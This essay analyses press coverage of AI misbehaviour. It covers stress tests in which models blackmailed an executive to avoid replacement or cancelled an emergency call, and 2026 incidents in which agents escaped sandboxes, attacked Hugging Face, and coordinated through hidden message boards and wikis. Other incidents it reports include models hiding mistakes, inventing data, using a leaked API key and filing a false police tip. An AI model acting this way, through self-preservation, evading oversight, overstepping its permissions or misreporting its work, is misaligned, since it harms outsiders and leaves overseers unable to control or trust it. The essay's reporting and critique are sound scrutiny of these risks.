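| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | About 0% | About 0% | 0% |

The 96% for Claude Opus 4 means that it tried blackmail in 96 of 100 runs with the same instructions and emails. It doesn't directly measure the rate in ordinary use, which also depends on how often a working agent has a compelling motive, knows a compromising secret and has no other option. If that happened in one job in a million, and the agent behaved as it did in the test, there would be slightly less than one case of blackmail per million jobs. Nobody knows how often such situations arise, and Anthropic said it was not aware of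 any such blackmail outside tests.

The rates also depend on the prompts, which the researchers had repeatedly rewritten to make two Claude models, Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4, more likely to misbehave. A similar search aimed at Gemini or GPT-4.1 might have found scenarios in which those models did worse than Claude, so the table is a poor way to rank companies. Small changes in wording also affected the rates. Llama 4 Maverick didn't blackmail anyone until the researchers added a short passage to the prompt, after which it did so in 12% of runs.

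VentureBeat reported that leading models had blackmail rates of 65% to 96% when both pressures were present. Five of the 16 models were below that range, and four of those five were at 15% or less. But Anthropic had encouraged this focus on high rates by opening its post with a chart of five popular models, all at 79% or above. VentureBeat also rejected the idea that the behaviour was a bug, writing that the systems "didn't just malfunction" but had deliberately chosen harm. EnterpriseAM, a business newsletter, told readers that blackmail wasn't "just a Claude quirk", and mentioned that the tests were hypothetical.

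By 29 June, Fortune (2025) was using stress tests like these in a story about weak regulation. It pointed out that European AI law deals mainly with how people use models, not with how the models behave. It also quoted an academic, Goldstein, who said competition drove even safety-minded companies to keep trying to beat OpenAI to the next release.

### Warning, role-play or promotion?

In *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, Salib (2025) read the results as a sign that worries about rogue AI were no longer only science fiction. The title refers to Anthropic's most extreme scenario, which the company called "extremely contrived". In it, the executive is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model can cancel the call for help. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled the call in 94% of runs and GPT-4.5 in 7%.

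The warning draws on an old theory, which Hinton explained to Quanta by saying that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise it must survive to achieve the goals people give it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, answered that someone sent to fetch a coffee doesn't start accumulating the world's resources. The tests partly support both of them. Models produced Hinton's argument almost word for word, reasoning that they couldn't serve American interests after a shutdown. But GPT-4o didn't blackmail anyone in 85 of 100 runs with the same motive, so such reasoning isn't inevitable.

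The control runs are the best evidence that motive mattered. With no threat and no conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, although the emails still revealed the affair. In a separate espionage test, the researchers guaranteed that the model would not be replaced, yet all 16 models leaked secret documents to a supposed rival in at least some runs. The espionage result is arguably broader than the blackmail result, though much less memorable.

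Quanta objects that humans had told such models what to care about. That is true of Apollo's renewable energy test, and it probably explains the behaviour of GPT-4.1, whose blackmail rate fell from 80% to about zero without an assigned goal. It doesn't explain Claude Opus 4, which still resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs without one. Anthropic couldn't say whether this came from something like a drive for self-preservation, from bad reasoning about the company's interests, or from suspicion of the set-up.

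One possible explanation for the blackmail is that the models were role-playing. Quanta compares chatbots to improvisers who accept whatever scene they are given and continue it plausibly. In a scene with a guilty secret, a deadline and a cornered machine, blackmail is an obvious next step. Anthropic conceded much of this, warning that putting all the important facts side by side may have encouraged the models to use them. It called this a "Chekhov's gun" effect, after the playwright's rule that a gun on stage must eventually go off.

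The researchers tested whether Claude Opus 4 misbehaved because it recognised a test. In 500 further runs, they told it to decide first whether the situation was an evaluation or real. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it classified the situation as real (21.4% of the total), but in only 6.5% of those where it classified it as an evaluation (64.8%). This counts against the idea that the model was just performing for its testers, and suggests that tests could underestimate the problem. But models don't always write down what drives their behaviour, as Anthropic acknowledged. A model playing the role of a threatened machine would also have its character treat the threat as real, so these figures can't rule out role-play.

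Later work made the role-play explanation more likely. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write that Claude treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned about how an AI would behave in one. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. The researchers took this as a sign that the model was slipping out of the character they had trained.

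Mitchell, who thinks people overestimate these systems, nevertheless told Quanta that a system with control of someone's money could do catastrophic harm even if it was only role-playing. A real threat sent by email could also harm its recipient whether or not the agent was playing a part. Supporters of the warning and of the role-play explanation therefore disagree less than they suggest. They differ over why a model behaves this way, and so over what would stop it.

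According to Quanta, there is also a commercial reason to publish such stories, because frightening accounts of a product's abilities are "the best advertising money can't buy". There is evidence that Anthropic meant the test to make an impression. A member of its alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with "results that are visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). That aim explains the affair and the deadline in the test scenario better than scientific need does.

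The publication was intended for policymakers, not customers, and would have been an odd advertisement. It reported that Claude had the joint highest blackmail rate and explained how Anthropic had cornered the model. Anthropic also released its code for others to repeat the experiments. The company may well still have gained a reputation for power or responsibility. That possible benefit is a good reason to want outsiders to run the code, but it doesn't help explain why competitors' models made the same threats.

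### Could lurid coverage discourage openness?

Five days after the launch, Goldman (2025) argued in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, published in Fortune's *Eye on AI*, that Anthropic deserved credit. She called the results "transparent", while others were calling them "scary" and "crazy". She complained that headlines about scheming and blackmail could leave people wondering whether every chatbot was plotting against them, and could teach other companies to keep quiet. Fortune itself had run Nolan's story about the engineer's affair four days earlier.

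Social media users attacked Anthropic over another test in the card, in which the model reported apparent wrongdoing to the authorities, and some said the results made them distrust both the model and the company. Before the launch, an Anthropic product manager had told Goldman that publishing the company's safety standards would put pressure on other laboratories to improve. But if the first company to publish gets the worst headlines, other laboratories could feel pressure to publish less.

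Goldman's examples of secrecy don't show this happening, because they came before the blackmail coverage. That spring, Google had published a thin report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying that it wasn't a frontier model. Both companies evidently had other reasons for disclosing so little. Anthropic kept publishing after the headlines, and released its much longer follow-up within a month. Goldman's argument is about incentives, and whether companies have since disclosed less is a separate question. She proposes more disclosure with more context, which is sensible but doesn't help much here, since Anthropic had supplied the context and the headlines left it out.

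### Did stories about evil AI cause it?

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, reports that the company now believes the behaviour arose largely because the model picked it up in its first stage of training, on huge amounts of text, and later training failed to correct it. The other main possibility Anthropic had considered was that later training was accidentally rewarding the behaviour. When the company trained Claude 4, nearly all its alignment training consisted of ordinary chat, with no examples of an agent using tools such as email.

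To test possible remedies, the researchers first showed Claude Sonnet 4 thousands of examples of an AI declining to misbehave in scenarios much like the tests. This cut the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. They got a similar improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a human faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice.

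Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on invented stories about AIs behaving well, and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic intends Claude to have. In one experiment, training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement persisted through further reinforcement learning.

According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in the test. That is real progress, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike it. The researchers experimented on models whose first stage of training predated the June 2025 post, to guarantee that they hadn't been trained on accounts of the scenario. Newer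 models may have been trained on hundreds of articles about Kyle Johnson. Since Claude Opus 4 behaved much better when it called the situation a test, the publicity may have made the test less informative. Anthropic says it still can't rule out that Claude would take catastrophic action in some other situation.

The press focused on the science fiction explanation. Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction. Three days later, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had "traced" the behaviour to science fiction, though it also described the company's new emphasis on teaching reasons. IFLScience, a popular science site, jokingly blamed "science fiction writers". The joke shifts responsibility away from the company, whose own explanation included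 a gap in its safety training.

The experiments don't establish that evil-AI stories caused the blackmail. The researchers added stories about good AIs and saw an improvement, but they didn't remove the evil-AI stories and train the model again. The added stories could have helped even if the evil-AI stories hadn't caused the problem. The researchers also don't know which feature of their stories helped. It may have been the psychologically healthy characters they took care to write, or any set of stories about kind AIs might have worked as well.

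They didn't test news reports either. Coverage of the blackmail test can't have caused the original behaviour, because Claude Opus 4 finished training before anyone wrote about the test. The closest evidence on non-fiction comes from the 2025 system card, where Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's earlier research, probably because its training data included published transcripts of those experiments. If transcripts can have this effect, articles quoting a model's threats might too. To find out, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the articles.

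## How were the agent incidents of 2026 reported?

In 2026, agents acted on real servers and websites, including one run by a police department, whereas the engineer and company in Anthropic's earlier blackmail test were fictional. Reporters could no longer tell readers that nobody outside the laboratory was affected, and many presented the incidents as signs that companies were struggling to control their agents. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, and for a few weeks reporters wrote as much about extinction as about what the agents had done.

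### From staged tests to real targets

Incidents during real use were accumulating before the summer. METR took 24 cases for its catalogue from public documents and believed most of them had happened during real use. Companies shared two more with it anonymously. But 13 of the 24 public cases came from a single system card, for Claude Mythos Preview, and few people read system cards compared with the news.

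The break-in at Hugging Face in July changed that, but its scale became clear only in August. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Reuters reported that the incident also compromised four accounts at four other companies. One of these companies, Modal, confirmed that its systems were affected.

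Another case that month began in a British government test. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published evidence of an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that they found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that people had edited only about 20 times in the previous decade. Someone had deleted the pages, and the researchers rebuilt them from the site's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged the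 next day that its agents had used wikis as improvised message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

The break-in and the British case both started in tests, but nobody had designed those tests to provoke an attack on an outsider. This makes the usual objection to the blackmail result, that the researchers had cornered the model and practically invited it to misbehave, much weaker here. However, the institute ran its test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, and OpenAI's models were also running without their usual refusals, so neither case shows how often a model sold to the public would do the same.

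By August, newspapers were combining the cases. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British researchers into one story about models that "tried to cheat" on tests of their hacking skills. Because several companies' models were involved, there was a stronger case for treating the incidents as a safety signal. But the newspaper also wrote that the models used tricks, including impersonating humans, to break into other companies' networks. Readers would not have guessed from this that the fake accounts in the British case targeted the maintainer of a software project, or that they did no harm.

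Some writers also reinterpreted older stories. A forum post from late July, *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, lists three "warning shots" from OpenAI's training and counts GPT-4o's flattery as the first. Listed alongside a break-in, the flattery looks more like part of a pattern than a one-off bug. But all three cases come from one company, so they are better evidence about OpenAI's choices than about AI in general.

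### Seven reports of one disclosure

On 16 September, OpenAI published six more cases and a procedure for disclosing others. An unreleased model wrote summaries to help it continue long tasks, and OpenAI found 27 that included instructions to ignore its normal constraints. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol left itself notes to hide mistakes and invent missing data. A model looking up earnings figures for a California county used someone's leaked API key (a password for software), failed to get the figures and made them up. In two more cases, models uploaded files to public websites without permission. In the sixth, models in supposedly separate training runs passed messages through one of OpenAI's internal systems.

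Only some of these incidents affected anything outside OpenAI. Two news stories gave readers facts they needed to judge the list. Constantin (2026) wrote near the top of *Not solved*, a story for The Next Web, that all six incidents involved unreleased models or training runs. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, repeated OpenAI's caution that the cases don't show how often misalignment occurs.

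Reporters changed other details when they rewrote the announcement. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* described behaviour that the company had "observed in the last six months". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) said that the incidents had occurred in that period. But Axios' *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) dated two of the uploads to October and January, about eleven and eight months before the announcement. OpenAI's wording and Axios' dates can both be right if OpenAI noticed the uploads late. Wheatley also described the procedure as one for users to report misalignment, whereas Fried and Sabin explain that OpenAI's employees flag suspected cases and its safety and alignment teams review them.

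In *Open AI Admits to List of 'Concerning' Behaviors in Tech*, published on the politics and media site Mediaite, Leeman (2026) wrote that agents had been "mistakenly uploading files". This wording makes the uploads sound accidental, but the models uploaded files to get something done, such as obtaining a citation, and in one case they did so despite instructions to use only local files.

One reporter's work can also appear in many places. Associated Press' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) ran under the same headline at ABC News (2026) and on the website of KSFR, a public radio station in New Mexico. The headlines page of the Society of Environmental Journalists carries the opening of a *New York Times* report as *OpenAI Discloses Six New Incidents of ‘Concerning’ A.I. Behavior* (SEJ, 2026).

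The table compares seven reports, an illustrative sample chosen for variety. SEJ's item is the closest to a digest, and the sample includes no analytical newsletter or podcast.

| Report | Headline | First source quoted | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wire story, at ABC News | "OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly" | OpenAI's post | Agents are getting smarter and more determined, and they collaborate and conceal | OpenAI's procedure, which other developers could copy |
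| *New York Times*, excerpted by SEJ | "OpenAI Discloses Six New Incidents of ‘Concerning’ A.I. Behavior" | OpenAI's post | The industry hasn't solved alignment and monitoring | Evidence that outsiders can examine |
| Fried and Sabin, Axios | "OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents" | Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI | Weak security controls, and capabilities that grew faster than expected | Disclosure to set deadlines, better internal controls |
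| Constantin, The Next Web | "OpenAI discloses six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data" | OpenAI's post | The industry hasn't solved alignment and monitoring | Disclosure, and evidence that outsiders can examine |
| Kobie, ITPro | "OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents" | OpenAI's post | The industry hasn't solved alignment and monitors too little | A regular procedure instead of ad hoc revelations |
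| Wheatley, SiliconANGLE | "OpenAI unveils new framework … as it reveals six more worrying incidents" | OpenAI's post | The industry hasn't solved alignment and monitoring | OpenAI's procedure, and perhaps a pause in development |
| Leeman, Mediaite | "OpenAI Releases List of ‘Concerning’ Behaviors In Its Tech Amid Growing AI Fears" | OpenAI's post | None given | Common standards for disclosure, more oversight and slower development |

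Someone who read all seven reports would have had much less than seven independent accounts. All seven quoted OpenAI first, which was hard to avoid on the day because nobody else had seen the models' records. SiliconANGLE and *The New York Times* also define misalignment in nearly the same words, so either one borrowed from the other or both used the same source.

In both the flattery episode and the 2026 incidents, reporters largely adopted the framing of the company they were writing about. During the flattery episode in April 2025, OpenAI explained what was wrong with one update, and most outlets reported a bug. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that the industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed "for much longer", and most of these reports treated the cases as a warning about safety.

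Small omissions made OpenAI's admission sound stronger. "For much longer" implies that the industry could responsibly continue at full speed for a while. Chen left those words out when speaking to Axios, and without them the statement suggests that the pace was already irresponsible. Kobie also left them out, and wrote that the industry "was not monitoring enough", which makes an unsolved technical problem sound like a lack of effort. *The New York Times*, The Next Web and SiliconANGLE kept the words.

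Two reports went beyond OpenAI's post to explain the cases. Fried and Sabin introduced the security frame. They got Chen to concede that OpenAI's own controls had been too weak, and added that many security experts thought basic precautions could have prevented many such incidents. The wire story quoted an almost opposite view from Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, who said that smarter agents are becoming harder to contain with traditional security. Su called OpenAI's procedure a step in the right direction, but "internal and voluntary".

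Reporters could learn more when they could talk to somebody affected. On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. It had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the tip was marked as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. But Fortune's report on the false tip also quoted the police, who called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", which shifted the focus of the story from a model's confusion to negligence.

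### How a resignation turned the story to extinction

Coxon was 27 and had worked at Anthropic for four months. According to Leeman, his resignation statement warned that unchecked AI could "kill us all" within a decade. An earlier Mediaite story described the chill the warning had sent across the internet, and another described Sean Hannity of Fox News asking Coxon whether he was peddling alarm like the fears about the Y2K computer bug.

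Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, followed with a long statement calling on the industry to slow down. In Leeman's summary, Amodei thought rogue agents could take over the entire internet within 12 months. Altman and Elon Musk backed the call, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind echoed it, according to Wheatley. All this had happened by 13 September, three days before OpenAI published its six cases.

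Reporters could therefore place the six cases in a bigger story. Kobie mentioned the resignation and possible existential risks in the third paragraph. The wire story described an "increasingly heated" debate about safety and said that AI bosses wanted a slowdown. Leeman went furthest, beginning with OpenAI's list, moving on to Amodei and the takeover of the internet, and ending with everyone dead within ten years. The article never mentions Hugging Face, the case that would have best explained why people were worried. By 25 September, Smith (2026) had titled an issue of *This Week in AI*, a weekly digest from the technical publisher O'Reilly, "AI's Safety Problem".

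The incidents bear somewhat on the risk of extinction, but only under two further assumptions. The agents ignored limits while trying to complete their tasks, and people who fear extinction expect much more capable agents to do the same with far worse results. That would require developers to fail to train out this behaviour as capabilities grow, and people to be unable to contain the agents or switch them off. An invented earnings figure is very weak evidence for either assumption. The attack on a company by hundreds of agents working together is better evidence that containment can fail, though OpenAI and Hugging Face did stop them.

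Zvi Mowshowitz had discussed a version of this problem in July, in a newsletter about an earlier OpenAI report. In those cases, the models mostly seemed to leave their sandboxes to announce that they had finished their work. One submitted a code change to a public contest for training a small language model quickly, and the next six record-breaking entries used it. Mowshowitz called this "seemingly" great news, because the models weren't hiding what they did. But if other models had escaped for worse reasons and kept quiet, nobody would know. This is a sensible reason not to be reassured by harmless cases, but it isn't evidence that such models exist, because it would apply equally if they didn't.

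### Did the press relay unsupported claims?

In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, the technology writer Karl Bode (2026) argued that the whole news cycle rested on "baseless CEO comments" and one young man's feelings. He wrote that Coxon and others had given "zero evidence" that software was about to kill everyone, yet *The New York Times* had told its listeners that Coxon was engaged in a "rebellion" that would "change everything".

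Bode also claims that such talk serves the industry by making companies' software seem more capable than it is and by making it easier to pass laws that protect those companies from competition. It also lets executives blame the technology for their own decisions, and distracts the public from harms such as pollution, lost jobs and flawed systems that deny people care. News outlets benefit too, Bode argues, because they can attract clicks without challenging anyone powerful.

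Much of this is fair. Four months at a company is little time to learn its secrets, and if Coxon offered no evidence, his resignation shows only that he was sincere. A reporter could have asked what Coxon had seen at Anthropic that outsiders hadn't. Bode's worry about protectionist laws also has support within the industry, since Wheatley reports that some AI executives thought a slowdown would help the leading companies entrench themselves. Yann LeCun had made a similar complaint the year before about Anthropic's hacking report.

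But Bode misdescribes the claim that needed checking. He says the press told the public that software had gained human-level awareness, and he says Coxon thinks it has become sentient. The warning as Leeman reports it doesn't require either, because a machine could do enormous damage without being conscious. Bode also lists the idea that software has "slipped its leash" among the things he calls documentably false, though OpenAI had already admitted that its agents had escaped a sandbox and attacked another company. He mentions the "agentic AI hacks" only as what prompted Coxon to speak out. Some of his other arguments, such as asking whom Coxon voted for, have no bearing on whether the agents are dangerous.

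The best reply to Bode is that much of the evidence came from outsiders, and OpenAI didn't want all of it known. It hadn't disclosed the wiki incident, so unpaid publicity is a poor explanation for that story. On 9 September, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that independent researchers had found more sites that the agents had reached. Fortune (2026) reported that two members of Congress had asked OpenAI after the break-in whether it knew of similar cases, and that one of them said the company had refused to answer.

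In a letter to Altman, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) expressed "serious alarm" at what he called a more sprawling campaign by the agents to evade safeguards than OpenAI had disclosed. The letter is evidence that officials took the incidents seriously, but it adds little evidence about the agents because it draws on others' earlier findings.

These findings justify alarm about whether companies can control and monitor the agents they already run, but they don't justify a date for the end of humanity. Bode is right that reporters should have asked for more evidence before repeating such a date. The two claims need different evidence, but articles like Leeman's moved from one to the other without comment, which made it easy for readers to accept both or dismiss both. Someone who found Coxon unconvincing might well have concluded that nothing much had happened at Hugging Face.

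Bode also wrote that nobody was slowing down, but Altman told the journalist Alex Heath in the summer that OpenAI had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold because unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Mowshowitz quoted Altman's remark as a sign that the problem went beyond one break-in. Only OpenAI could confirm the pause, however, and it seems to have delayed Astra very little, since Blumenthal's letter of 9 September already described GPT-6 Astra as the company's newest model.

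### What happened to the follow-up findings?

Later findings could correct the first reports, but only if people heard about them. One of the most useful was METR's account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Both could be called cheating, but they need different remedies. A developer can respond to theft by storing the answers more securely, but attempts to find out what the grader rewards probably come from training, and agents may make them in any task that appears to be scored. This would fit the July paper about graders that Apollo Research lists.

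The finding got some coverage but had little visible effect on how reporters later summarised the break-in. Axios published highlights of the investigation on 29 August, and Kahn returned to the incident three days later under a headline about the need for all companies to rethink how they secure agents. On 17 September, Kobie wrote that the agents had hacked Hugging Face "in order to solve a test question". The wire story that day mentioned a "rogue AI system", in the singular, and gave no motive. Fried and Sabin didn't give one either, although their outlet had covered the investigation.

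News of more victims spread better. Within five days of the Nightingale Collective's report, Reuters, SiliconANGLE and Fortune had all covered the wiki incident or its aftermath, and a senator had written to OpenAI about it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* joked that a standard for disclosing "meltdowns" meant people should expect more of them. A newly discovered website is easier to present as news than a better explanation of an old attack, because it fits in a headline and readers don't need to remember the earlier story. These are only a few articles, though, and the wiki story was also attractive because OpenAI had kept it quiet.

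The British case had a similarly awkward follow-up in October, when the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had replayed the scenario and told Claude Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person. This did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. This is more troubling than the original incident because it counts against the simplest excuse, that the model thought nobody real was involved. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. A two-sentence summary could easily include the improvement and omit this reason to doubt it.

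California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported under the headline *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The suit turns the negligence frame into a legal claim, and may test Bode's prediction that no big technology company will be held accountable for anything. Nobody appears to have counted how many outlets covered the suit, or how prominently, so its coverage can't be reliably compared with that of the break-in. Lawsuits also develop slowly, and much of what this one can add comes after the filing, when the state can demand internal documents that OpenAI would not have to show a reporter.

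## Should reporters write that a model lied, wanted or went rogue?

On 23 September 2026, a week after OpenAI published its six cases of misalignment, the Associated Press (AP) reminded journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand". The AP, whose style guide many newsrooms follow, advised them to avoid giving these systems human characteristics. Headlines about misbehaviour often use anthropomorphic language, which ascribes human thoughts, wishes or feelings to a machine. *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) reported angry replies from people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

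The AP Stylebook gained a chapter on AI in August 2023 (Fortune, 2023). The AP's announcement, *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* (Meir), already warned against giving AI human characteristics or gendered pronouns, and noted that the people who build these systems have their own biases and aims. In May 2026 the AP added an entry on the "AI agent", which it describes as a system designed to act autonomously for a person or institution (Roush, 2026, *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*). So the AP accepts that a machine can act, but not that it has desires. Its own reporters don't always follow this guidance. Six days before the reminder, the AP's story about OpenAI's six cases mentioned a "rogue AI system".

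Instead, the AP told reporters to explain what a system does and how well, who built it, and whom it could affect. The columnist Anika Collier Navaroli quotes this advice in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*. Reporters can follow it without deciding whether machines think, but they could also remove every human verb from a story and still not mention who built the system.

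It isn't clear how common the problem is. *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems* (Draisey, 2026) reports that Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune looked for humanising language in a worldwide database of news writing. According to Digital Journal's summary of the study, they found it less often than many people might assume, and its meaning depended heavily on context. This fits Ryazanov and colleagues' finding that the share of such sentences fell after ChatGPT's release. But both studies cover AI news in general, and reporters have more reason to write that a model wanted something in a story about blackmail than in one about an AI company's share price.

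### Do human terms protect companies?

The best-known examples come from Parker Molloy's 2025 article *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings*. In one, the Wall Street Journal sent subscribers a notification saying that ChatGPT, in a moment of self-reflection, had "admitted to fueling a man's delusions". The man, Jacob Irwin, believed he had found a way to travel faster than light, and ended up in hospital several times. His mother then typed "please self-report what went wrong" into the chatbot, and it generated text that read like a confession.

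"Admitted" is a poor word here, whatever one thinks about machine minds. People take an admission seriously because the person making it knows what they did and usually has a reason to deny it. A chatbot asked to explain what went wrong will probably give an explanation, whether or not it is correct. The chatbot's "confession" added very little to the evidence in the transcript of Irwin's conversations.

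Molloy's other main example is NBC's headline "AI chatbot Grok issues apology for antisemitic posts". Molloy says that xAI, the company behind Grok, had posted the statement, and suggests "Musk's AI Company Apologizes After Chatbot Posts Hitler Praise" instead. This is clearly better because the company apologises in it, though the chatbot still posts the praise.

According to Molloy, headlines like these give companies "a perfect shield" against accountability. Molloy credits the Journal's article with damning reporting on OpenAI, including a former employee's remark that the company was trading safety off against shipping new models. But the notification left this out, and many subscribers will have read nothing else. One of Molloy's own alternative headlines, "OpenAI Knew Its AI Was Dangerous, Kept It Running Anyway", names the company but is unfair because it goes further than the evidence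 in the article. OpenAI had found one update too flattering and withdrawn it, and Irwin's harmful conversations took place the following month.

Navaroli argues that AI companies began describing their products in human terms, which hid the flaws that people had designed into them, and that journalists add to the problem by borrowing the companies' words. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone*, say that such language also lets big technology companies control the debate about regulation. The complaint extends to words for ordinary errors. PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026) covered a request on Bluesky for the AP to ban "hallucinate" as "industry-friendly".

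*How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) offers the most thorough alternative to this kind of wording. Bender and Inie would replace "hallucination" with "undesirable output", "goal" with "success condition" and "AI agent" with "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", which they like partly for its unpleasant acronym. They admit that some of their suggestions are clunky. They also recommend making people the subjects of sentences, so that "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT".

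Making a responsible person or organisation the subject of the sentence works well when a person is directing the software, but much less well when an agent does something nobody asked for. "OpenAI used its agents to attack Hugging Face" is false, because it implies that OpenAI ordered the attack. "Undesirable output" is too vague, because it could refer to flattery, an invented earnings figure or a threat, and readers need to know which.

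Other critics, including Davis in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, argue that human terms can exaggerate the threat from AI. In a New York Times opinion article, *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They’re Human*, Weatherby (2026) accepts that some of this language is harmless, such as addressing a chatbot as "you". But Weatherby thinks that words such as "cheating" have spread from AI research into headlines and policy, and have fed panic about machines out of control. This is hard to reconcile with Molloy's complaint, since readers who panic about AI may well want its makers regulated more strictly.

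### The argument over "agent civilizations"

The AP's reminder came soon after a dispute over a very popular essay, *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026). In late August, Patel retold the Hugging Face break-in and the events around it for people who didn't want to read two long technical reports. Patel wrote that three secret AI "civilizations" had risen and fallen inside OpenAI, and that agents became "giddy with excitement" when they found messages from one another.

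Anil Seth, who studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, objected almost phrase by phrase. *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) reprinted the core of his reply. According to Seth, agents are lines of code that don't experience anything, so they can't be excited, die or sacrifice themselves. He said they also can't assume, want or figure out anything. He objected to human terms because they distract from OpenAI's lax containment and testing, lead people to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourage calls for AI rights.

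Seth is right to object to "giddy". Patel's evidence for it was text the agents generated, including "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", which the essay could have quoted without claiming that they felt anything. His objection to "discovered" is weaker. One agent found that it could create directories in a shared storage system, then used their names to leave messages for other agents. The word implies that the agent's behaviour changed once it had this information, and the records support that. Seth also compares agents following their code to the way "water finds its way down a slope", which is misleading because OpenAI's programmers never wrote instructions for this behaviour. It came out of training, and the company didn't expect it.

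Patel's essay is also weak evidence that human language distracts from a company's failures, because Patel described OpenAI's. Patel wrote that OpenAI had accidentally set impossible tasks during training, and that it seemed to have got "lazy" with a grader that checked only whether an agent had the right code. Readers may still have remembered the civilisations better than the grader. Marcus also quotes Jared Kubin, an investor who described the same events as processes writing text files to a shared drive with badly set permissions, and asked where the humans were. Kubin's version makes OpenAI's mistakes much more obvious. But Kubin wrote that the agents "just" wrote files and directory names, and left out that hundreds of them were using those names to coordinate.

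One of two arguments that the philosopher Henry Shevlin, who works at Google DeepMind, has made for using human terms is that people routinely use words for mental states "without literal commitment", as quoted by Landymore. His example is an AP film review that described Optimus Prime, a fictional robot, as mourning and loving. The example is weaker than the argument, because misunderstanding a fictional robot won't lead anyone to make a bad decision. Similarly, a driver who says the satnav wants them to turn left misleads nobody, since everyone in the car knows roughly what a satnav is. But newspaper readers can't be relied on to know which words about an AI agent are figures of speech.

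Shevlin's other argument is better. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) quotes a post in which Shevlin warned of "insufficient anthropomorphism", because people who think of these systems as tools will imagine them as "far more inert, passive, and dumb" than they are. This resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which is predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. An engineer who expected agents to seek a high score by any available route would have worried about shared storage, while one who thought of them as tools carrying out instructions might not have.

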